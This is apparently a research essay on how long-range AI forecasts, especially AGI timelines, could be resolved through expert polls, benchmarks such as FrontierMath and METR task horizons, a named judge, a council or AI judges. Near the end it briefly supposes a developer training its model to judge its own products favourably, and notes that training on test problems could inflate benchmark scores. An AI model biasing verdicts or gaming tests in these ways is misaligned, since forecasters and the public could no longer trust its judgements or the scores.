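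A fixed panel reduces this problem because its answers in different years are correlated. If the same 60 people vote every year and none changes their mind, all ten polls give the same result, so the chance of a majority stays at 18% however often the organisers ask. In practice some people will change their minds and others will leave, so the figure will be between 18% and 87%. But an unlucky choice of members can give the wrong result year after year.

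Under a first-majority rule, a real but temporary swing in opinion, like the one after the launch in 2035, can settle the question even with a bigger sample or a fixed panel. The question then stays settled, even if support falls to 44% the next year. A fixed-date poll is less exposed because it would register the swing only if it happened to fall during it.

### Why a majority can also come too late

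India shows how long recognition can take. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but denied having a nuclear weapons programme, and it declared itself a nuclear power only after further tests in 1998. In a study that began in 1988, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters when India would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons. A forecaster who knew all about India's bomb would still have been wrong to predict a declaration by 1993.

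A panel can also fail to recognise a capability that exists. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2022, many gave future dates for tasks that Levermore judged AI could already do. If AGI first appears inside a laboratory, outside experts may need months to get access to it and longer to test it in every occupation LEAP's definition covers. Some will wait to see what their colleagues say. A poll taken during that time may still show a majority of noes, which would make the recorded date later than the true one.

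Organisers can guard against premature majorities by requiring a supermajority or two majorities in a row, but both rules lengthen this delay. The table compares them in two invented situations. In the first, AGI doesn't exist, but for ten years 45% of experts think it does. In the second, AGI arrives just before a yearly poll in which 45% of experts would say yes, and this share then rises by five percentage points a year. The delay runs from that poll to the one that settles the question. Every poll uses a new random sample.

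| Rule | Chance of wrongly declaring AGI within ten years | Average delay if AGI has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| First majority, 60 people | 87% | 1.4 years |
| Two majorities in a row, 60 people | 23% | 2.9 years |
| First vote of at least 60%, 60 people | 13% | 2.9 years |
| First majority, 1,000 people | Under 1% | 1.5 years |

With 60 people, the stricter rules prevent most false declarations but add a year and a half to the delay. A sample of 1,000 does better than either rule, but LEAP has only 339 experts, so it couldn't draw a new sample of that size every year. Even a large sample can't correct a mistake that most experts share.

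If the rule requires two majorities, the organisers can treat the second poll as confirmation and date AGI to the first. This cuts the average error to 1.9 years, a reduction the table doesn't show, without making false declarations more likely. A 60% threshold doesn't allow this correction, and a large panel will never reach that threshold if expert opinion settles at 58%.

Another possibility is to use the repeated polls only to decide whether AGI has arrived, and then ask the panel what year it arrived. Forecasters wouldn't have to predict how slow their colleagues will be to recognize it, but hindsight would affect the answer.

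### Scoring against a consensus that moves

Organisers who don't want to wait for these polls can give forecasters an interim score based on what the panel believes at an earlier date. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide forecasting platform that would do this for claims about the distant future, using early indicators, comparisons with other forecasters and payments in stages. It would label the results as provisional. The platform is only a proposal, so it has produced no evidence of how well such scores would work.

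An interim score can quickly become outdated. LEAP asked the same question about AI's impact in 2025 and 2026, and returning panelists' average forecast on the technological Richter scale rose by 0.20 for experts, 0.39 for superforecasters and only 0.07 for the public.

Suppose the institute scored these forecasts by their squared distance from the consensus, so that lower scores are better. One forecaster predicted level 7.8 in the summer of 2025 and another predicted 8.2. The table shows their scores against each group's average at each date.

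| Consensus used | Score for 7.8 | Score for 8.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2025 (7.86) | 0.004 | 0.116 |
| Experts, 2026 (8.06) | 0.068 | 0.020 |
| Superforecasters, 2025 (7.50) | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 (7.89) | 0.008 | 0.096 |

The forecaster who said 7.8 wins easily if the experts are polled in 2025 but loses if they are polled nine months later, even though neither forecast has changed and 2040 is still far away. She wins on both dates if the superforecasters are polled instead. The organisers would have to choose both the date and the group in advance, because either choice can decide the winner.

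The change would look even larger if the organisers used the panel's most common answer instead of its average. The most common answer among superforecasters moved from "technology of the decade" (level 7) in 2025 to "technology of the century" (level 8) by 2026.

Answers shifted much more between older surveys. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 13 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022. A forecast of 2045 made in 2022 would have been 15 years too early by that year's median of 2060, but only two years too early by the 2023 median of 2047. It would have been three years too late by the December 2024 median of 2042.

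A later consensus is based on more evidence, so it will usually be a better standard for judging forecasts than an earlier one. But it can also reflect a passing mood. A forecaster who expects enthusiasm about AI to peak in 2027 and then fade would get her best interim score in 2027 by sounding more optimistic than she is. The organisers could weaken this incentive by keeping most of the prize for the final poll, but forecasters would then again have to wait a long time for most of their reward.

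### Money that arrives decades later

Long waits are especially harmful in prediction markets, because traders have to commit money as well as time. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a panel votes in 2050 that AGI exists. A trader thinks this is 80% likely, but she could earn 5% a year on her money elsewhere. A dollar due in 24 years is worth 31 cents to her today, so she would pay at most 25 cents for the contract (80% of 31).

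She has little reason to bet on "no" either. She gives "no" a 20% chance, so a contract that pays $1 if the panel votes no is worth 6 cents to her. If the two prices have to add up to $1, she'll buy "no" only when "yes" costs at least 94 cents. When "yes" costs between 25 and 94 cents, she does better by keeping her money elsewhere. She therefore wouldn't correct a market price of 40 or 90 cents for "yes", even if she were sure of her 80% estimate.

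The organisers could solve this by paying interest on traders' deposits. Traders can also sell before 2050, but someone who plans to sell next year is betting on what other traders will think next year. Play money doesn't remove the problem, because users can still put it into questions that resolve sooner.

A first-majority rule also makes some forecasters wait much longer than others. Those who predict AGI can collect as soon as a majority agrees. Those who predict no majority before 2100 have to wait until then, and at 5% interest a $100 prize paid in 2100 is worth less than $3 today. Sceptics therefore have less reason to do careful work or to bet at all, which could make a market price too high even if traders' opinions were evenly balanced.

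### What earlier long-range forecasts show

Hardly anyone has tested whether people can forecast decades ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for past forecasts of ten years or more for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, but found it hard to learn much from them. Most gave no probabilities, and few studies included a simple method, such as extending a trend, to compare them with. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known studies had gone back to check the forecasts' accuracy, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

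Many of the forecasts were also too vague to check. One from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests, or one that could beat people at chess, would count. He notes that a human judge could in principle settle almost any vague forecast, but that this would often be too expensive.

Even precise forecasts can become hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 or over in 2000 at about 232 million. A study that Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 or over. If a population count can be this hard to check after 33 years, a question about AGI will need a fallback, which is one argument for having a poll ready.

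The best evidence so far comes from Tetlock's long-running study, reported in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, specialists and other forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

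| Topic | Specialists' average Brier score | Other forecasters' average Brier score | Rise in error per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

The specialists were clearly better than the other forecasters on nuclear weapons. They also beat a simple rule that assigned every country the same probability, even though the rule used the true frequency of new nuclear powers, which nobody could have known in advance. The specialists had no advantage on borders, where errors also grew faster as forecasts looked further ahead. Between a 5-year and a 25-year forecast, the Brier score rose by an estimated 0.10 or so for borders and about 0.04 for nuclear weapons.

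These results show that forecasts 25 years ahead can be useful, but they are weak evidence about AGI. The sample included four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. Specialists could also learn from countries that had already acquired nuclear weapons, whereas AGI has no past cases to learn from. Opinions about when it will arrive have moved by more than a decade in a single year.

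The study also shows how much a disputed verdict can matter after 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues had counted the border between China and India as unchanged. When they counted it as changed instead, the average Brier score for 25-year border forecasts rose from 0.15 to 0.17. The effect was small because the average included 39 other questions. With a single question about AGI, the whole score would depend on the disputed verdict.

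### Futures in which nobody holds the poll

Some forecasts may never be settled because the panel no longer exists. The most likely reasons are ordinary, such as an institute running out of money. If the panel ends for reasons unrelated to AI, the forecasters' effort is wasted, but this doesn't favour early or late dates.

It does bias the forecasts if the panel is more likely to disappear in some futures than in others. Let *p* be the chance that AGI exists by the date of the poll, and *s* the chance that the panel survives to vote if it does. Suppose for simplicity that the panel always survives if AGI doesn't exist, and always votes correctly. The best forecast then depends on how the organisers treat a missing poll. If it counts as a no, the chance of a yes is *ps*. If they cancel the question, forecasters should consider only the futures with a poll, and the chance of a yes is

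*ps*/(*ps* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of surviving its arrival. She should report 72% rather than 80% if a missing poll counts as a no, and 78% if it cancels the question. If the panel's chance of surviving is 50%, she should report 40% and 67% respectively. Read literally, LEAP's question about AGI would resolve to no if the panel disappeared without ever agreeing, but the institute's announcement doesn't discuss this case.

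The date of the poll matters most for forecasts of catastrophe. In 1997 Tetlock's participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average of 11% and the others 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got the better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73. A large enough war might also have left nobody alive to score the forecasts.

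Organisers can score a forecast of human extinction only if extinction hasn't happened, so someone who gives extinction by 2100 a 6% chance gets her best score by reporting zero. For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic scoring rule, which very heavily penalises people for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens, but nobody would be left to apply that penalty after an extinction.

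## What could settle these forecasts instead of a poll?

Organisers could also settle a long-range forecast with a measurement, a single named judge, a small council or an AI system. A good method tracks what the question was about, resists manipulation by people with a stake in the answer, and will still exist in twenty years. Like polls, these alternatives have trouble with all three.

### A benchmark with errors in it

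FrontierMath looks like an ideal measurement. Mathematicians wrote the problems, Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them unpublished, and a computer checks the answers. LEAP's question is about the best score on the three easier tiers. Murphy and colleagues report that the median forecast for the end of 2030 was 75% among experts and 50% among the public.

Many FrontierMath problems turned out to contain errors. Epoch AI released a second version in June 2026, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrections and five removals, affecting 128 of the original 300 problems in those tiers, or 43%.

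Under LEAP's rules, the institute goes back to the April 2025 version. This keeps the test the same for every forecaster, including its errors. If the stored answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit. If all 128 stored answers were wrong, a perfect model would score about 57% and could not reach the experts' 75%.

That is the worst case, since some errors may not have affected the answer, and a model may sometimes make the same mistake as the problem's author. A month before the release, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, which would put the ceiling at about 67%. A top score of 57% would be closer to the public's median forecast, while 67% would be closer to the experts'. A perfect model would score 100% on the corrected problems, and the experts would then win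 easily.

If nobody can run the old version, or if nobody reports scores for a year because models already score above 90%, the institute and at least three outside experts will decide the answer. The institute may also adjust or reject a score if a model has trained on the problems. So a question meant to be settled by measurement can still depend on the judgement of fewer people than a poll would involve.

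Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a market on the hardest tier, has the opposite rule and follows an updated version if the difficulty is comparable. This avoids the wrong answers, but somebody has to decide what counts as comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists twelve corrections and seven removals, which left 43 of the original 50 problems.

When FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch had warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news article. Epoch declared the tier saturated. Manifold's traders had at one point given only a 4% chance that an AI would score at least 90% by the end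 of 2026.

A high score can also mean different things. Jay Pantone, who wrote that last problem, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 problems that mathematicians hadn't solved, and Astra solved two (3%). A 2025 question about whether AI would master research mathematics by late 2026 could have been settled as a yes using one test and a no using the other.

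FrontierMath also illustrates the risk of manipulation, because OpenAI funded it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had access to all 290 private problems in the easier tiers and to the solutions of 237. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53. The gap wasn't statistically significant. But with only 53 solutions withheld, chance alone typically produces a gap of seven or eight points, so this check could miss a modest unfair advantage. On the hardest tier, the model did worse on the problems OpenAI could see, which is somewhat reassuring.

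### Task horizons that outgrew the tasks

METR's time horizon seems closer to what people mean by general ability, because it covers tasks of many lengths. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers fit a curve to an AI system's success at tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a human expert. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

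In a simple version of this curve, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and a system completes 80% of them. Its horizon is then 8 × 4^(1/*b*) hours, which is 32 hours if *b* is 1 and 16 hours if *b* is 2. The shorter tasks reveal little about *b* if the system nearly always succeeds at them, so the result depends on assumptions about tasks that nobody has run.

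METR's time horizons became harder to use for settling forecasts in 2026. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed more than 80% of the suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the same forecast could have been settled differently before and after the correction. METR also warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

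METR can build longer tasks, and a new suite needn't disrupt a long trend. METR changed suites in January, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found the same doubling time of 196 days over the full series, though the old and new trends shared their earliest points. But longer tasks can be harder to score automatically. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) presented METR's next update, which included open-ended tasks. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations and METR's researchers judged them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

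That result supports Naam's criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that tests with automatic scoring favour clear-cut tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research work. A horizon of several weeks on METR's tasks might therefore be weak evidence that AI could replace a researcher.

When Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests for automating AI research, the company had to rely on opinion instead. It surveyed 16 of its own researchers on whether the model could fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's job, and they said no, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

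Few benchmarks last long enough to settle long-range forecasts. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) examined 52 benchmarks and found 25 on which no model in the families it covered had reached 80%. Of these, 23 were from 2024 or 2025, and the other two, both tests of video understanding, were from before 2023.

Human contests may last longer than benchmarks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests entering AI systems in competitions where people already judge one another's work, such as short-story contests and best-paper awards. Anonymous entries would make favouritism difficult. The International Mathematical Olympiad has existed since 1959, much longer than any AI benchmark in use today, and in 2025 its official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. LEAP's rapid scenario includes a novel of prize-winning quality, which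 a literary jury could assess better than a panel of computer scientists. But a contest can settle only the part of the scenario it tests, and the organisers could ban AI entries.

### Waiting for Nick Bostrom

Having a single person settle a forecast avoids disputes about turnout and the make-up of a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where forecasters estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by certain dates that AGI exists. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar reports these median answers.

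| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts (five people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A survey after the tournament asked about AGI directly, defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that brings about an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2100 forecasts about Bostrom gives about 43% by 2070.

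If the superforecasters were sure that Bostrom would recognise AGI when it arrived, then to get from 13% to 43% they would also have to give him about a one-in-three chance of saying AGI had arrived by 2070 when it hadn't (0.13 + 0.87 × 0.34 ≈ 0.43). They probably didn't think he was that unreliable. More likely, they expected him to use a looser definition. Different people also answered the two questions, 78 in the later survey and about 30 in the tournament, and the later survey offered no reward for accuracy.

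The tournament also asked when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median was 2060. The same straight-line estimate puts their even chance of Bostrom affirming that AGI exists at about 2077. The apparent forecast therefore varied by decades depending on whether the question relied on a set of tests, a named judge or a direct definition.

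Forecasters can study what a named judge such as Bostrom has written about AGI, and his standard may change less than that of a panel whose members come and go. But one person is easier to lobby than several hundred, and his mistakes aren't offset by other people's. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so a question that runs until then needs a rule for choosing his successor, who may understand AGI differently.

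### A council that reads the evidence

In 2019 Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber proposed an AI Forecasting Resolution Council as a compromise between one judge and a large panel. It would start with at least five members, each with a technical background in AI and some understanding of forecasting. It might later grow to 20 or more, drawn from different organisations and research fields. Any forecasting project could send it questions.

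The council would meet about once a quarter. For each batch of questions, members would spend an hour on a first evaluation and two hours agreeing on verdicts, with perhaps two to six hours of overhead. They would receive background reading and a symbolic payment, and would decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote. The founders planned to publish the verdicts in a collection that could guide later decisions, much as earlier court cases do. But members didn't have to justify their votes, so readers might not have learned the reasons for the verdicts.

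The council was better suited to questions that need investigation than to those that need only a quick opinion. Its founders gave the example of a forecast, made in 2000, that by 2020 a program would learn to play Othello at a superhuman level by playing against itself. The technology almost certainly existed by 2020, but nobody had bothered to build the program. The forecast was wrong if read literally, but a council could decide that the program was feasible. It could also compare results on an old benchmark with those on its replacement.

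Council members would also have more time per question. LEAP's experts spend a median of 44 minutes on a survey of about six questions, or about seven minutes per question. A council member with a batch of six would spend half an hour on each, not counting overhead. If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.1, averaging five judges is as precise as averaging about 3.6 independent ones, and averaging 339 is as precise as averaging about 9.7. A council of five would match the larger panel's precision if the extra work cut each member's typical error by about 40%. This assumes that discussion doesn't make the members' errors more alike.

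A council could also commission its own tests. It would be hard to check LEAP's definition of AGI in every non-physical occupation, but the council could test a system in 30 chosen at random. One clear failure would show that the system didn't meet the definition. Passing all 30 trials wouldn't prove that it did, but a system that fell short in a tenth of these occupations would do so only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so the council would have better evidence than most voters in a poll will have.

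The original council seems not to have lasted. Its founders launched it as an experiment, with a first round of about a year. The later *Long list of AI questions* includes questions written for such a council but says that using them would require one willing to do the work, which suggests that none was readily available. Volunteers might serve for a year for a symbolic payment, but settling a question about 2046 needs an organisation with money and a plan for replacing members.

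On Metaculus, only staff administrators can settle a question, and they treat the written rules much like a contract. Besides answering yes or no, they can call a question "ambiguous" if the facts are too uncertain, or annul it if events have overturned one of its assumptions. Leaving the question unscored protects forecasters who reasonably read it differently, but cancelling a question about AGI after 20 years would waste all their work.

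Metaculus also tries to avoid such disputes by rejecting most questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to settle, with exceptions for important ones. That limit is sensible for a site with thousands of questions, but 15 minutes isn't enough to examine whether AI can do the work of a tax lawyer.

A small group can spend more time on a question, as METR's researchers did in 2026 when they investigated Anthropic, working with the company's data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave those answers little weight because employees had put little effort into them, and because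 speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than it should. A council deciding whether AGI exists would face the same problem if the best system were still inside a laboratory. It could commit in advance to voting yes only if the company lets it publish the main evidence, though this might delay recognition of a real AGI.

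### AI systems as judges

AI systems can settle questions with far less human work. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and settled the 1,499 questions. The researchers added an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 for the 131 questions on which the copies disagreed. An expert needed an average of 13 minutes to settle one question carefully, so settling all of them by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

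The researchers estimate that the system was about 95% accurate. Their method adds one imaginary error and one imaginary success to the expert's sample of 100, which contained four errors, giving an error rate of 5/102, or 4.9%. The true error rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 9.8%. About 71% of the questions resolved to no, so a system that always answered no would have been about 71% accurate.

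This is good evidence that AI can settle ordinary questions about court cases or market prices within a few months. It is much weaker evidence for questions about AGI, partly because the researchers' filter would probably have excluded them. The researchers started with 14,073 candidate questions and kept only those that other AI agents rated highly for quality and clarity and considered "very certainly" possible for an agent to settle.

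The system was also poor at recognising when a question had no fair answer, catching only one of the three questions in the expert's sample that needed annulling. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the 1,499, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. An AGI question could depend on this kind of decision, such as whether to accept a company's own test results. AI systems showed a similar weakness in the METR evaluation in November, where they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

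Manipulation would be easier too. If an agent relies on search results, people with money on the answer can publish pages for it to find. A developer could train its model to judge the developer's products favorably, and using several copies of the model offers little protection because they share the same training. Whoever writes the agents' instructions also has some influence over the verdict. In Bosse and colleagues' study, the two agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on about 100.

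Today's models will also be obsolete by 2046. Organisers could keep a copy of one, but it might not process the evidence available then correctly. If they promise to use the best model available, forecasters have to predict the output of a system that doesn't exist yet. Using that system to decide whether it was itself AGI would also be odd.

For now, AI works better as an assistant to human judges. In Epoch's review of FrontierMath, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked, according to 量子位. An AI system could similarly collect evidence for a council, list the strongest arguments on each side, and point out where the rules are unclear.

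### Matching the question to the method

The table compares each method with a poll.

| Method | Does it track the question? | Who could manipulate it? | Will it exist in 20 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert poll | Yes, as the voters understand it | Voters with a stake; whoever chooses the panel | Only with steady funding and recruitment |
| Benchmark or task horizon | Only the part it tests | AI companies that see or train for the test | Rarely |
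| Named judge | Yes, as that person understands it | Anyone with influence over the judge | Only with a successor |
| Council | Yes, if it gets enough evidence | Whoever appoints it or controls the evidence | Only with a permanent host |
| AI system | Well for recorded facts; unproven for AGI | Its developer; people who plant false evidence | A newer model will replace it |

A benchmark is a good choice for forecasts about a narrow capability over a year or two. Its rules should specify in advance what happens if somebody finds errors, and the simplest rule is to drop the faulty problems and score the rest of the original set. For longer forecasts, official statistics on jobs or electricity are safer because governments have reasons to keep collecting them. AI resolvers suit large numbers of short-range factual questions, as long as a person checks a random sample and every case where the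 resolvers disagree.

A named judge makes most sense for a bet between two people who both trust the judge. A council is better for deciding whether AI could do something that no laboratory has tried, or whether a system meets a detailed definition of AGI. Only a poll directly measures when experts agree that AGI has arrived.
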